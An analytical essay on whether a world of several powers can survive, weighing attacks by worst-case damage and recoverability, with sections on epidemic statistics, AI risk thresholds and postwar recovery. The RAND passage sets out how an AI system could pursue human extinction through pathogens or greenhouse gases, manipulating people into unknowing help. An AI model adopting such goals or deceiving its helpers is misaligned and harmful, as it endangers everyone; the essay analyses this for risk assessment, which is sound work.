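# Weighing attacks by worst-case damage and recoverability when judging whether a world of many powers can last

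## Why a world of several powers is thought to need strong defenses

In the study of war, the offense-defense balance compares the difficulty of attacking with the difficulty of defending. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have used it to explain why states sometimes arm and fight and at other times leave each other alone. It also bears on whether a world of several independent powers can last or must end in one ruler or in ruin. The usual view is that such a world lasts only if defense beats offense.

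Attack and defense meet in many domains, though people who argue that a world of several powers needs strong defenses often speak as if there were only one. Hackers, germs, missiles and tanks face different defenses, and the damage from a successful attack varies even more. A company can restore lost files from a backup, whereas deaths are permanent. A narrower claim is therefore that offense dominance matters more when the worst damage it permits is greater and harder to repair.

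### Measuring the balance

Loosely speaking, offense has the advantage when a state finds it easier to destroy its neighbor's army and seize land than to defend its own. This involves two separate questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. If stopping a dollar of attack takes three dollars, each side buys offensive weapons and every purchase alarms the other, which drives an arms race. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, a state does better to strike first or wait to be attacked. This matters most in a crisis, because a government that expects to lose by waiting may start a war it never wanted.

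Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The same ratio works for goals other than territory, and for domains other than land war (a domain is a kind of conflict with its own weapons and defenses, such as cyber, biological, nuclear or conventional). A domain is defense-dominant if the ratio is above 1, meaning defense is cheaper, and offense-dominant if it is below 1, meaning attack is cheaper.

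In an invented example, Northland wants a mountain province of its neighbor Eastland, which spends $10 billion guarding it. If Northland needs $30 billion to take the province, the balance, which is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, is 30/10 = 3, well in favor of defense. If Northland wants all of Eastland instead, the balance drops to 1, because Eastland has long borders and few soldiers and must spend $60 billion to guard everything against an attack that also costs $60 billion. Against Southland, a flat country with an open coast, Northland needs only $5 billion to overcome a defense that costs $10 billion, so the balance is 0.5.

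Even at a balance of 3, Northland can take the mountain province if it has $35 billion to spare. The ratio determines how unequal two states must be before one can conquer the other. If the balance is b and the defender spends D, the attacker has to spend more than b × D. At b = 3, an attacker must spend more than three times as much as the defender, so small states can survive beside large ones. At b = 0.5, it needs to spend only a little more than half as much, so either of two equal neighbors can overrun the other, and whichever attacks first wins.

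So nobody can state "the" balance between two countries without first naming the goal and the attacker. Southland's prospects against Northland are a separate calculation from Northland's against Southland. Geography enters as well, and so do treaties. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each fleet could then expect to win near home and struggle far away, which brought the two governments close to a defense-dominant ocean by agreement. (The Philippines stayed exposed.)

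The risk from a weapon also depends on who might want to use it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, said in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that biological weapons are very risky in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower. A great power has other ways to threaten its rivals, while a small group may have no other way to threaten anyone on that scale.

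Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the same AI system can be offense-dominant in one area of use and defense-dominant in another. A pattern-recognition program, for example, can detect an intruder on a network or help one avoid detection. They also treat society as a whole as the defender, rather than one state facing another as in the classic theory, because the effects of releasing an AI system are not limited to one adversary. This choice has some merit when the question is whether all the powers can survive together, but it obscures the fact that they may also attack each other.

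Glaser and Kaufmann think critics have exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance between offense and defense, but governments have badly misjudged it. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would reward the attacker. Trenches and machine guns instead gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. In 1939 the French and British expected another deadlock, but in 1940 German armor broke through in the Ardennes. Both errors concerned land warfare, which soldiers had studied for centuries, so estimates for weapons that nobody has yet used on a large scale should have wider margins of error.

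### Three ways for a plural order to end

A plural order is a world in which several powers stay independent and none can impose its will on all the others. It need not be peaceful or fair. Europe still had several great powers after Poland vanished from the map in 1795. A plural order can survive wars, lost provinces and even the loss of a member, but three things are incompatible with it.

A single power may conquer the rest. This is easier when offense has the advantage, and each victory adds resources for the next and leaves fewer opponents to join forces. Superior technology can also let one power conquer the rest, even if offense has no general advantage. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines that only one country's military has AI systems that outthink everyone else. He cannot see how the other countries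 would defend themselves, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice.

Another possibility is general devastation, in which no power ends up on top but the damage passes the ruin threshold, the point beyond which independent states cannot rebuild themselves. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when a pathogen spreads beyond the country that released it.

Finally, powers that cannot protect themselves may end the plural order voluntarily, at least in form, by handing their defense to a central enforcer with the right to search every laboratory and data center and the means to punish whoever refuses. Even if that enforcer were benign, the plural order would be over, because one institution could impose its will on all. Limited cooperation does not have this effect, since a treaty against one class of weapon leaves its members as independent as before in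 everything else. Amodei, who is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, makes an exception for biological weapons, arguing that dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

Strong defenses are appealing because they make all three endings less likely. If attacking is hard, attempts at conquest fail or never start, and attackers who do try cause less damage. States that can defend themselves also have little reason to give up their arms to an enforcer, because the lack of a world government is far less dangerous when neighbors cannot quickly overrun each other.

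*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the view that stronger defenses always help. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack, and their welfare follows a U-shaped curve as offense gains the advantage. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because attack is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. They do worse when offense has a large advantage, because war is likely, and worst somewhere in between. States that start from strong offense dominance could therefore become worse off if their defenses improve modestly. But the model measures the states' welfare, and a plural order can be poor and overarmed and still be plural. The result is better read as a warning about modest improvements in defense than as a case for letting offense keep its advantage.

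### The weakest link

On the strictest view, powers that want defense to have the upper hand need it to have that advantage in every domain. This view rests on the weakest-link rule, by which a whole is only as secure as its least secure part. Because the attacker chooses the domain, the defender has to hold in all of them. A country may have mountains on its frontier, excellent air defenses and well-guarded computer networks, but none of these helps against a rival who attacks with a contagious disease.

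Corsi and colleagues argue that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense. Attackers also choose when to strike. After its 1984 bombing of the Brighton hotel narrowly missed Margaret Thatcher, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

Some people argue that if even one cheap technology can kill everybody, giving defensive tools to all the powers does not save them, because the same tools and knowledge also reach whoever wants to use that technology. They conclude that a central authority must control access, which would end the plural order they set out to make safe.

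One difficulty, which the argument covers only briefly, is that an easy attack may still be a bad bargain for the attacker. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody traces the attack and loses 40 if the victim catches him, and that victims catch one attacker in four. His expected gain is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and his expected loss is 0.25 × 40 = 10, so he does not attack, even though no defenses would have stopped him. Large operations also involve more people and leave more traces than small ones, which tends to make discovery more likely. This deterrent works only on people who calculate and have something to lose, so it does little to stop a group that is willing to die with its victims.

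The other difficulty is that saying one opening is "enough" for an attacker leaves out what it is enough to do. A foreign service that can always get into a ministry's email gains something valuable, and may keep gaining it for years, but it has not conquered or devastated the country. One weak point is enough to end the plural order only if an attack through it does more damage than that order can survive. The cost ratio does not measure that damage, so it could be 0.5 both for defacing websites and for spreading smallpox.

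### The claim in three steps

The severity-weighting claim starts from this gap. Its steps are:

1. Only losses beyond some threshold end a plural order. Below it the powers suffer, recover and remain several.
2. Domains differ in how much damage a successful attack can do, and in how much of that damage people can repair.
3. So a plural order can tolerate offense dominance in some domains and not in others.

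The third step needs slightly more than the first two supply, because domains must not only differ but fall on both sides of the threshold. If the worst attack in every domain, after repairs, fell short of ruin, offense dominance would be tolerable everywhere. If the worst attack in every domain went past the threshold, the weakest-link argument would apply fully, and defense would have to win in all of them. The claim has practical value only between these two cases. The phrase "in proportion to" is also in some tension with a threshold, since it suggests a sliding weight and a threshold sorts domains into two groups. The choice between them determines how to combine several balances into one verdict, and that choice is harder still when smaller losses pile up faster than people can repair them.

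Amodei reasons along these lines without setting out the premises. He pays more attention to biology than to cyberattacks partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and certainly would not kill as many as biological attacks could. He also thinks the balance between attack and defense may be more tractable in cyber, where he sees at least some hope that defense could keep up with AI-led attack, given proper investment. He expects less of defense in biology because a pathogen spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing large numbers of people.

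He says AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some of them on a large scale and for state espionage, while the biological catastrophe he describes is still a forecast. He nevertheless ranks the biological threat above cyberattacks, which makes sense only if the size of the worst case counts for a great deal. But the ranking doesn't isolate the role of severity, because he gives two reasons for it, one about damage and the other about the balance between attack and defense, and he thinks both point to biology. A harder test would be a domain where the two reasons conflict, with defense hopeless and the damage small, or defense promising and the damage immense. He also doesn't say, when comparing biology with cyberattacks, how much of the damage people could repair.

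Hendrycks and his co-authors use a cut-off, whereas Amodei uses a ranking. Their strategy for states competing over very powerful AI would restrict a technology only if it is both offense-dominant and catastrophic. It would not restrict a technology that makes attacks easy but does limited harm, or a dangerous one that is easier to defend against than to attack with. The powers would remain separate and deter one another from destabilizing AI projects by threatening sabotage. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks explained that they might still cooperate over biology because rogue actors could more easily threaten the superpowers' survival if such capabilities spread. The strategy thus applies the severity claim to policy by combining restraint in biology with rivalry in other domains.

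The idea that a society cannot recover as an independent power beyond some threshold of loss needs support from the history of societies that suffered very large losses. If an attacker can end a country's independence while killing very few people, deaths are the wrong measure for that threshold. Differences between domains can be checked against records of how long networks stayed down after cyberattacks, how many people epidemics killed, and how much damage spare capacity prevented. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the conclusion that some offense dominance is intolerable. No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, and few weapons could do more harm. Judged by severity alone, defense should be indispensable here, yet several powers have coexisted under this threat since 1949.

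## Severity ceilings: the worst an attack can do

The severity ceiling of a domain is the greatest damage that a successful attack or campaign can plausibly do there, given the defenses and backups in place. "Plausibly" is too vague to calculate with. One remedy is to choose a small probability, say 1 in 1,000, and set the ceiling at the loss that only 1 successful attack in 1,000 would exceed. If L is the loss and ε the chosen probability, the ceiling is the smallest value C for which

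P(L > C, given that the attack succeeds) ≤ ε.

A smaller ε gives a higher ceiling, so two people who agree on every fact about a weapon may still state different ceilings if they choose different values of ε.

The definition assumes that an attack succeeds, so it ignores how likely success is. Suppose a kind of bank fraud succeeds in half of all attempts and costs $2 million, while an attack on a continent's power grid succeeds once in a million attempts and costs $1 trillion. The expected loss per attempt, which is the chance of success times the damage, is $1 million in both cases, but the grid attack's ceiling is 500,000 times higher. If engineers make the grid ten times harder to break into, the expected loss falls to $100,000 but the ceiling stays at $1 trillion. To lower the ceiling, they need to limit the damage after a break-in, for example by keeping spare transformers.

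There is only one world of many powers, so nobody can average its end against the years in which it survived. An insurer can work with expected losses because it has thousands of policies and pays the claims on some with the premiums from the rest.

The worst loss on record can understate or overstate the ceiling. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the worst nuclear attack on record is one bomb on one city, but nine countries now hold more than 12,000 warheads. The record can overstate the ceiling if a defense has appeared since. For example, antibiotics now cure most cases of the plague that caused the Black Death if patients get them early.

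### One attack, a campaign or many attackers

Both a single attack and a campaign, which is a set of attacks that one attacker directs toward a common goal, have a severity ceiling. With nuclear weapons the campaign's ceiling is far higher, since one warhead can destroy a city and a campaign can destroy hundreds. With a contagious pathogen the two ceilings may be close, because a single release can spread as far as a hundred would.

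The worst a campaign can do may be less or more than the sum of what its attacks could do separately. Bombing the same city a second time adds little damage. But if forty towns lose their waterworks in the same week, each suffers more than it would have alone, because the neighbors that would have sent water tankers have none to spare.

Damage can also accumulate without any campaign. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Each bomb would destroy at most a city, but nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would keep destroying cities without coordinating. Bostrom concludes that the more destructive a single incident is, the harder it can be to cause and still endanger the world. A stated ceiling therefore needs a unit, such as one attack, one attacker's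 campaign, or all attacks in a year.

### What sets the height of a ceiling

The limit on damage is least obvious for a weapon that copies itself. Ten ordinary bombs do about ten times the damage of one, but an epidemic grows exponentially. If 100 people start an outbreak that grows by 40 percent a week, about 84,000 people are catching the disease each week after 20 weeks. At 50 percent a week, the number is about 333,000. A modest error in the growth rate thus throws the forecast off by a factor of four, and the error grows every week until the pathogen runs out of people to infect or public health measures take hold. Computer worms spread in the same way until they run out of vulnerable machines.

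If a weapon doesn't copy itself, its energy and the size of the stockpile matter more. Bostrom puts the Cold War peak at 70,000 nuclear warheads, nearly six times today's number. By dismantling warheads, governments reduced the worst damage a nuclear war could do, but proportionally less than they reduced the stockpile, because a few thousand warheads are enough to hit the most valuable targets.

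The damage a cyberattack can do depends largely on how many targets share a flaw. If 500 hospitals run the same program, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can enter all 500 with little more work than entering one. Running different programs in different hospitals protects them only as long as finding each new flaw takes the attacker some effort, and that effort is shrinking. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

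Catching the attacker lowers the ceiling on damage only for attacks that need continuing work. A spy who loses access to a network can do no more harm there, and an occupation ends when the army goes home. But a pathogen keeps spreading after the police arrest whoever released it, and some industrial greenhouse gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years.

Finally, the victims largely determine how much depends on the target. Malware that is a nuisance at a film-streaming company may kill people at a company that heats homes in January. A country that connects its water, power and hospitals to one network raises its own severity ceiling for cyberattacks, whatever attackers do.

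### Why past losses are a poor guide

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics that had each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. On their middle estimates, the Black Death alone accounts for about 39 percent of all the deaths. By comparison, the tallest of 72 adults accounts for less than 2 percent of their combined height. The average death toll is 4.9 million, while the median is only 76,000.

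Statisticians call a quantity like this heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large values make up much of the total. Cirillo and Taleb argue for a stronger property, a fat tail, in which the chance of a toll above x is proportional to x^−α. When α is 1, doubling x halves the chance. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of the data never settles because eventually another event is large enough to move it.

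Their own list, for example, puts Covid-19 at about 133,500 deaths because they were writing in April 2020. The official count later passed seven million.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that an epidemic's growth rate can be thin-tailed even though its death toll is fat-tailed. Suppose the toll is k × e^(rt), where k is the starting number, t is the time and r is a growth rate that varies from one epidemic to the next. If r follows an exponential distribution with mean m, very high growth rates are rare. But the toll exceeds x whenever r exceeds ln(x/k)/t, which has probability (x/k)^(−1/(mt)). This is a power law with tail exponent α = 1/(mt). With an average growth rate of 10 percent a week, α falls to 1 after ten weeks and keeps falling.

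A death toll cannot have an infinite average, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by setting an upper limit H at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion and stretching the data so that H moves to infinity. The stretching barely changes tolls far below H (150 million becomes about 151.5 million) but greatly increases those near it (7 billion becomes about 18.5 billion). They then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that works from the largest observations, to fit a curve to the 25 of the 72 stretched values that are above 200,000 deaths. Dutch engineers have used the same theory to set the height of dikes from the highest sea levels rather than the average. Cirillo and Taleb then undo the stretching to get back to real deaths.

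They estimate the tail parameter, 1/α, at 1.62, which makes α about 0.62. Far out in the tail, an epidemic that kills at least twice as many people is therefore only about a third less likely. Correcting the raw data raises the average toll from 13.9 million to 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, and from 4.9 million to 7 million for all epidemics.

Because old death tolls are often guesses, Cirillo and Taleb repeated the fit on 10,000 copies of the data in which every toll varied by up to 20 percent, and on another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics removed at random. The average still appeared infinite. These checks address unreliable records more than the uncertainty from having only 25 large events. With a standard error of 0.52, the tail parameter could be between roughly 0.6 and 2.6, and the average is finite if it is below 1. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this possibility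 in a footnote, but add that the variance would still be infinite.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a different curve, a log-normal distribution, to the same data. This distribution is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed, so its average and variance are finite. He then ran Cirillo and Taleb's diagnostics on 72 artificial epidemics drawn from it. The artificial data looked almost the same as the real data, even though their true average was finite. A power law fitted about as well as the log-normal for the 21 epidemics above roughly 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones. The estimate of α also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, as expected if the true curve were log-normal.

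Corral has the stronger statistical argument, because 72 epidemics are too few to establish a fat tail. But his fitted values still imply an average of about 25 million deaths, five times the average of the data. If an epidemic kills more than 33,000 people, the chance that the toll passes a billion is about 1 in 240 under his log-normal and about 1 in 35 under his power law. At an ε of 1 in 1,000, even the log-normal puts the ceiling for such epidemics at 4.5 billion deaths.

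That last number deserves little trust, since it extrapolates from a largest observed toll of 137.5 million. That toll is far below the size of the human population, and the data don't show where between the two the ceiling lies. As far as historians know, nobody designed any of the 72 epidemics. An attacker would choose the pathogen and where to release it, so even a natural record ten times as long could understate how bad a deliberate attack could be.

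### Building a ceiling from physical limits

An alternative is to ask what an attack would physically need and at what point it could go no further. A team of three at RAND, an American research institute, did this for human extinction in 2025, and its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, and left aside whether it would try.

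They found a limit to the damage nuclear weapons can do. Even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team found no such limit for pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of those it infected would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But an attacker could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly 100 percent of those infected and spread it quickly around the world. Communities that cut themselves off would remain, and the attacker would have to find some way of killing them too.

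The team thinks carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move as far as the poles. But a few hundred megatons of far more potent greenhouse gases could make it uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, though the producer would have to hide the gases from international monitoring.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause but cannot be ruled out, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would have to adopt extinction as its goal and gain control of the weapons or factories it needed. It would also have to get people to help it without noticing what it was doing, and then keep going after society had collapsed, since collapse alone would leave survivors. In a discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, one participant objected that an AI system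 that already controlled a population could take as long as it liked. If so, it could eventually kill the scattered survivors that a quick attack would miss.

The method has an advantage over curve-fitting, because anyone who disputes a limit can point to the quantity they think is wrong, such as the number of warheads or the area of farmland. But failing to find a route to extinction doesn't prove that none exists. Extinction is also too high a threshold for judging whether a plural order can last. The team set aside global catastrophe and societal collapse as too mild for its purposes. Its result for nuclear weapons is compatible with the end of every existing government, and 800,000 survivors out of eight billion would not amount to several independent powers.

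### Thresholds that people have written down

Philosophers, companies and legislators have all set thresholds for how much harm justifies unusual measures. These thresholds are minimums rather than ceilings, so a rule applies to any harm above its threshold, however severe.

Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade. Today 15 percent of the population is about 1.2 billion people. On the middle estimates in Cirillo and Taleb's list, two epidemics killed a larger share of the people then alive, the Plague of Justinian with about 29 percent and the Black Death with about 35 percent. On the lowest estimates, only the Black Death passed 15 percent.

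He set the bar below extinction because he was asking when a disaster is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. His figure marks the loss at which it might be worth giving up a plural order. It is little help in estimating how much loss a plural order can survive, and that ruin threshold could be higher or lower than his figure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its own models, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five criteria. The first four are a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, a harm that is severe by this definition, and a danger that people could not already cause without advanced AI. Fifth, the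 harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. An immediate harm therefore meets this criterion even if people can easily repair it.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

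California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets a much lower bar. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act originally covered harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's definition (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

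The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies to define their own tiers of risk rather than setting a fixed threshold in deaths or euros. It lists difficulty of reversal among the features that can help mark a risk as systemic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both the European code and the Californian law, uses the Californian figures. OpenAI also uses a separate definition in its Preparedness Framework, which it notes may differ from the legal one.

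| Threshold | People | Money | Duration or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 15% of world population dead | World output down by more than half | More than a decade, for output only |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate, or impossible to remedy |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | None |
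| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | None |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Difficulty of reversal is one factor |

Each threshold that has both a human and a financial figure implies a dollar amount per person. In California and New York it is $20 million per casualty, up from $10 million before legislators halved the number of people and kept the financial figure the same. At the low end of OpenAI's ranges, 2,000 people and $200 billion, it is $100 million. Bostrom's threshold implies less than half a million dollars per death, since it sets the loss of half of world output (roughly $110 trillion a year) for ten years against 1.2 billion deaths. These thresholds probably weren't meant to put a price on a life, but the two-hundredfold difference suggests that nobody has worked out which financial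 loss should be paired with which number of deaths.

The money clause can put very different attacks in one class. If an AI system takes over the controls of several factories and wrecks $1.2 billion worth of machines, that is a catastrophe under SB 53, even if nobody is hurt and the owners replace everything within a year. So is an attack in which an AI system helps a group make a virus that kills 40 million people. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists help with biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks under the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Grouping these attacks may be acceptable in a law that mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, since they should probably disclose both, but it would be a bad way to decide which domains have to favor defense.

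The words "single incident" can also exclude damage spread across many attacks. Forty separate cyberattacks that each destroy $900 million in property add up to $36 billion, but none of them reaches the threshold unless a court treats the whole campaign as one incident.

OpenAI's higher bar would exclude the wrecked factories, but a cyberattack that cost $300 billion and killed nobody would still count as severe harm alongside the virus. At the Critical level in both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI prescribes halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it describes the damage differently. For biology it describes millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. For cybersecurity it describes a catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems, but gives no number. Neither description includes a recovery time. Of all these thresholds,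 only Bostrom's clause on world output has one, so an economy that halved and was back to normal in five years would not meet his threshold.

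## Recoverability: which losses can be made good

Recoverability is how fully and how fast people can restore what an attack destroyed. Speed and completeness don't always go together. A hospital whose computers are down for a month may still get every record back, and a museum may reopen a week after a fire with half its paintings lost for good.

Recoverability also depends on what people are trying to restore. Suppose a missile wrecks a power station. The turbine is scrap, but electricity may return the same evening if other stations can supply the city. The economy takes longer, because factories lose orders and some customers find other suppliers. If many residents died or fled, the population may need decades of births and migration to reach its old size. The balance among the powers, meaning who is strong enough to hold out against whom, may have changed for good if a neighbor's army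 seized the mountain passes during the blackout, even though electricity has returned.

At each of these levels, "recoverable" describes a system, such as a city, and not the people killed. If a city regains its old population twenty years after an attack, other people have taken the place of the dead. An attack can therefore be recoverable and still be an atrocity.

### Measuring a loss over time

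Earthquake engineers have a way to compare a short, deep failure with a long, shallow one. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed it in 2003, in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. Let Q(t) be the percentage of normal service that people receive at time t. If the damage happens at t₀ and service is back to normal at t₁, the loss is

R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁.

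On a graph, this is the area between the lines for normal and actual service. If repair crews restore service at a steady pace, the area is a triangle, equal to half the initial loss times the repair time. A city that loses 60 percent of its water supply and restores it steadily over 10 days loses ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3 service-days, the equivalent of three days with no water. A city that loses 10 percent and restores it steadily over 10 years loses ½ × 0.1 × 3,650, or about 180 service-days, which is about sixty times as much.

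The measure can give a short, total outage the same score as a long, partial one. Three days without any water and thirty days with a tenth less water both count as three service-days, but the first can kill people, while the second mostly means brown lawns. For water, heating and hospitals, a planner would also want to know how far service fell at its worst.

"Normal" is also ambiguous for anything that grows. Suppose an economy growing by 2 percent a year loses a fifth of its output in an attack, then grows by 4 percent a year. It regains its old output in just under six years, but takes eleven and a half to reach the level it would have had without the attack. Either point could fairly count as recovery.

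### Why permanent losses weigh more

If service never returns to normal, t₁ never comes and the area grows without limit. Economists usually avoid infinite totals by discounting, or giving less weight to later years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a permanent loss of 10 percent of a service adds up to 0.1/0.03 = 3.3 years of full service, or about 1,200 service-days. That is roughly seven times the discounted total for the same loss when crews repair it over ten years.

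This calculation treats a permanent loss as merely a very long one. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, argued that there is a further reason to avoid permanent losses, because an irreversible choice gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

Suppose a government can dam a valley that may turn out to hold something valuable. The dam is equally likely to bring a net gain of 70 or a net loss of 50, so the expected gain from building now is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 50 = 10. If a year's survey would settle the question and the delay would reduce the gain by 5, the government can wait and build only if the news is good. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (70 − 5) = 32.5. If the government could later remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, building now would be worth 35, so waiting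 is better only because the government can't do that. This holds even if the government isn't cautious, as long as it expects to learn something.

Powers can change their defenses after a repairable disaster, but if they cross the ruin threshold they lose every later chance to correct the mistake. The value of keeping later choices open also counts against the central enforcer that some people propose as the remedy, since powers that gave up their arms to it probably could not take them back if they regretted it.

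The risk of permanent loss also compounds over time. If the chance of ruin is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding ruin for T years is (1 − p)^T. At 1 percent a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent, it is about 90 percent. A repairable disaster with the same 1 percent yearly chance is a much smaller problem. If each one takes ten years to repair, the powers survive and can expect to spend about ten years of the century rebuilding.

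The figure of 37 percent depends on the yearly risk staying the same for a hundred years. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the chance of never suffering ruin is about 82 percent. Powers that make steady progress against a danger can therefore accept some risk now. The yearly risk is also close to a guess. Several nuclear powers have coexisted for 77 years, but they would have had a 46 percent chance of doing so even at a yearly risk of 1 percent, so their survival does little to show whether the risk was 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

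A more basic objection is that ruin should not be treated as infinitely bad. If it were, any action with the slightest chance of causing it would be forbidden, and so would inaction, which has some chance of causing it too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). For example, a government that forbids research on dangerous pathogens reduces the risk of a leak but increases the risk of meeting the next epidemic without a vaccine. The objection seems right, so ruin needs a very large but finite weight, which allows a small reduction in one risk of ruin to be compared with an increase in another.

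People can also call a loss ruinous when it isn't. Someone looking at Hiroshima in August 1945 could reasonably have thought the city would never recover.

### How bombed cities came back

The Allied bombing of Japan destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities, about 2.2 million in all, and killed some 300,000 people. The cities lost two-thirds of their productive capacity. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the bombing to test whether a huge but temporary shock permanently changes a city's size. They had population figures for 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965, and could compare the bombed cities with the roughly 80 percent that had escaped almost untouched.

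Their test relates each city's growth after the war to what happened to it during the war:

growth 1947–60 = (ρ − 1) × growth 1940–47 + other influences,

where ρ is the share of the wartime shock that remains. If ρ is 1, the coefficient is zero and a city that shrank stays small. If ρ is 0, the coefficient is −1 and the city makes up everything it lost. Because cities also grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to bombs, Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to pick out the part of the wartime change that the bombing had caused.

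The coefficient was −1.05, so the typical city had fully regained its relative size within 15 years of the war's end. After adjusting for each city's prewar growth, the estimated recovery is somewhat slower, with the bombed cities making up about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Reconstruction money explains little of this. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, public rebuilding funds account for less than one percentage point of growth, which ranged from 55 to 96 percent. In a later paper on 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained even the particular industries it had before.

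Most of the population loss came from people fleeing. In the 144 cities with any casualties, an average of 1 percent of residents died, and many of the rest had homes, relatives and jobs to return to. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a better test of recovery from heavy loss of life, because the atomic bombs killed at least 20.8 percent of residents in Hiroshima and 8.5 percent in Nagasaki. Both cities returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than other cities.

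These results are limited evidence about national recovery. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of Japan's population, and if a war halved every city in a country, no share would change. The cities they studied were also in a country that still existed. A ruined city could draw people and goods from Kyoto, Sapporo and a countryside that bombers had mostly left alone, and more than six million Japanese soldiers and settlers came home from overseas after 1945. A country that loses most of its cities at once has no such surroundings to draw on.

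Cities do not always recover, either. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an essay on the firebombing of Tokyo, describes a 2004 study of Germany by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm. West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not follow the same pattern. Allied bombers had hit both halves of Germany, but the two halves then had different governments and economic systems, which suggests that recovery depends on more than how many houses survived.

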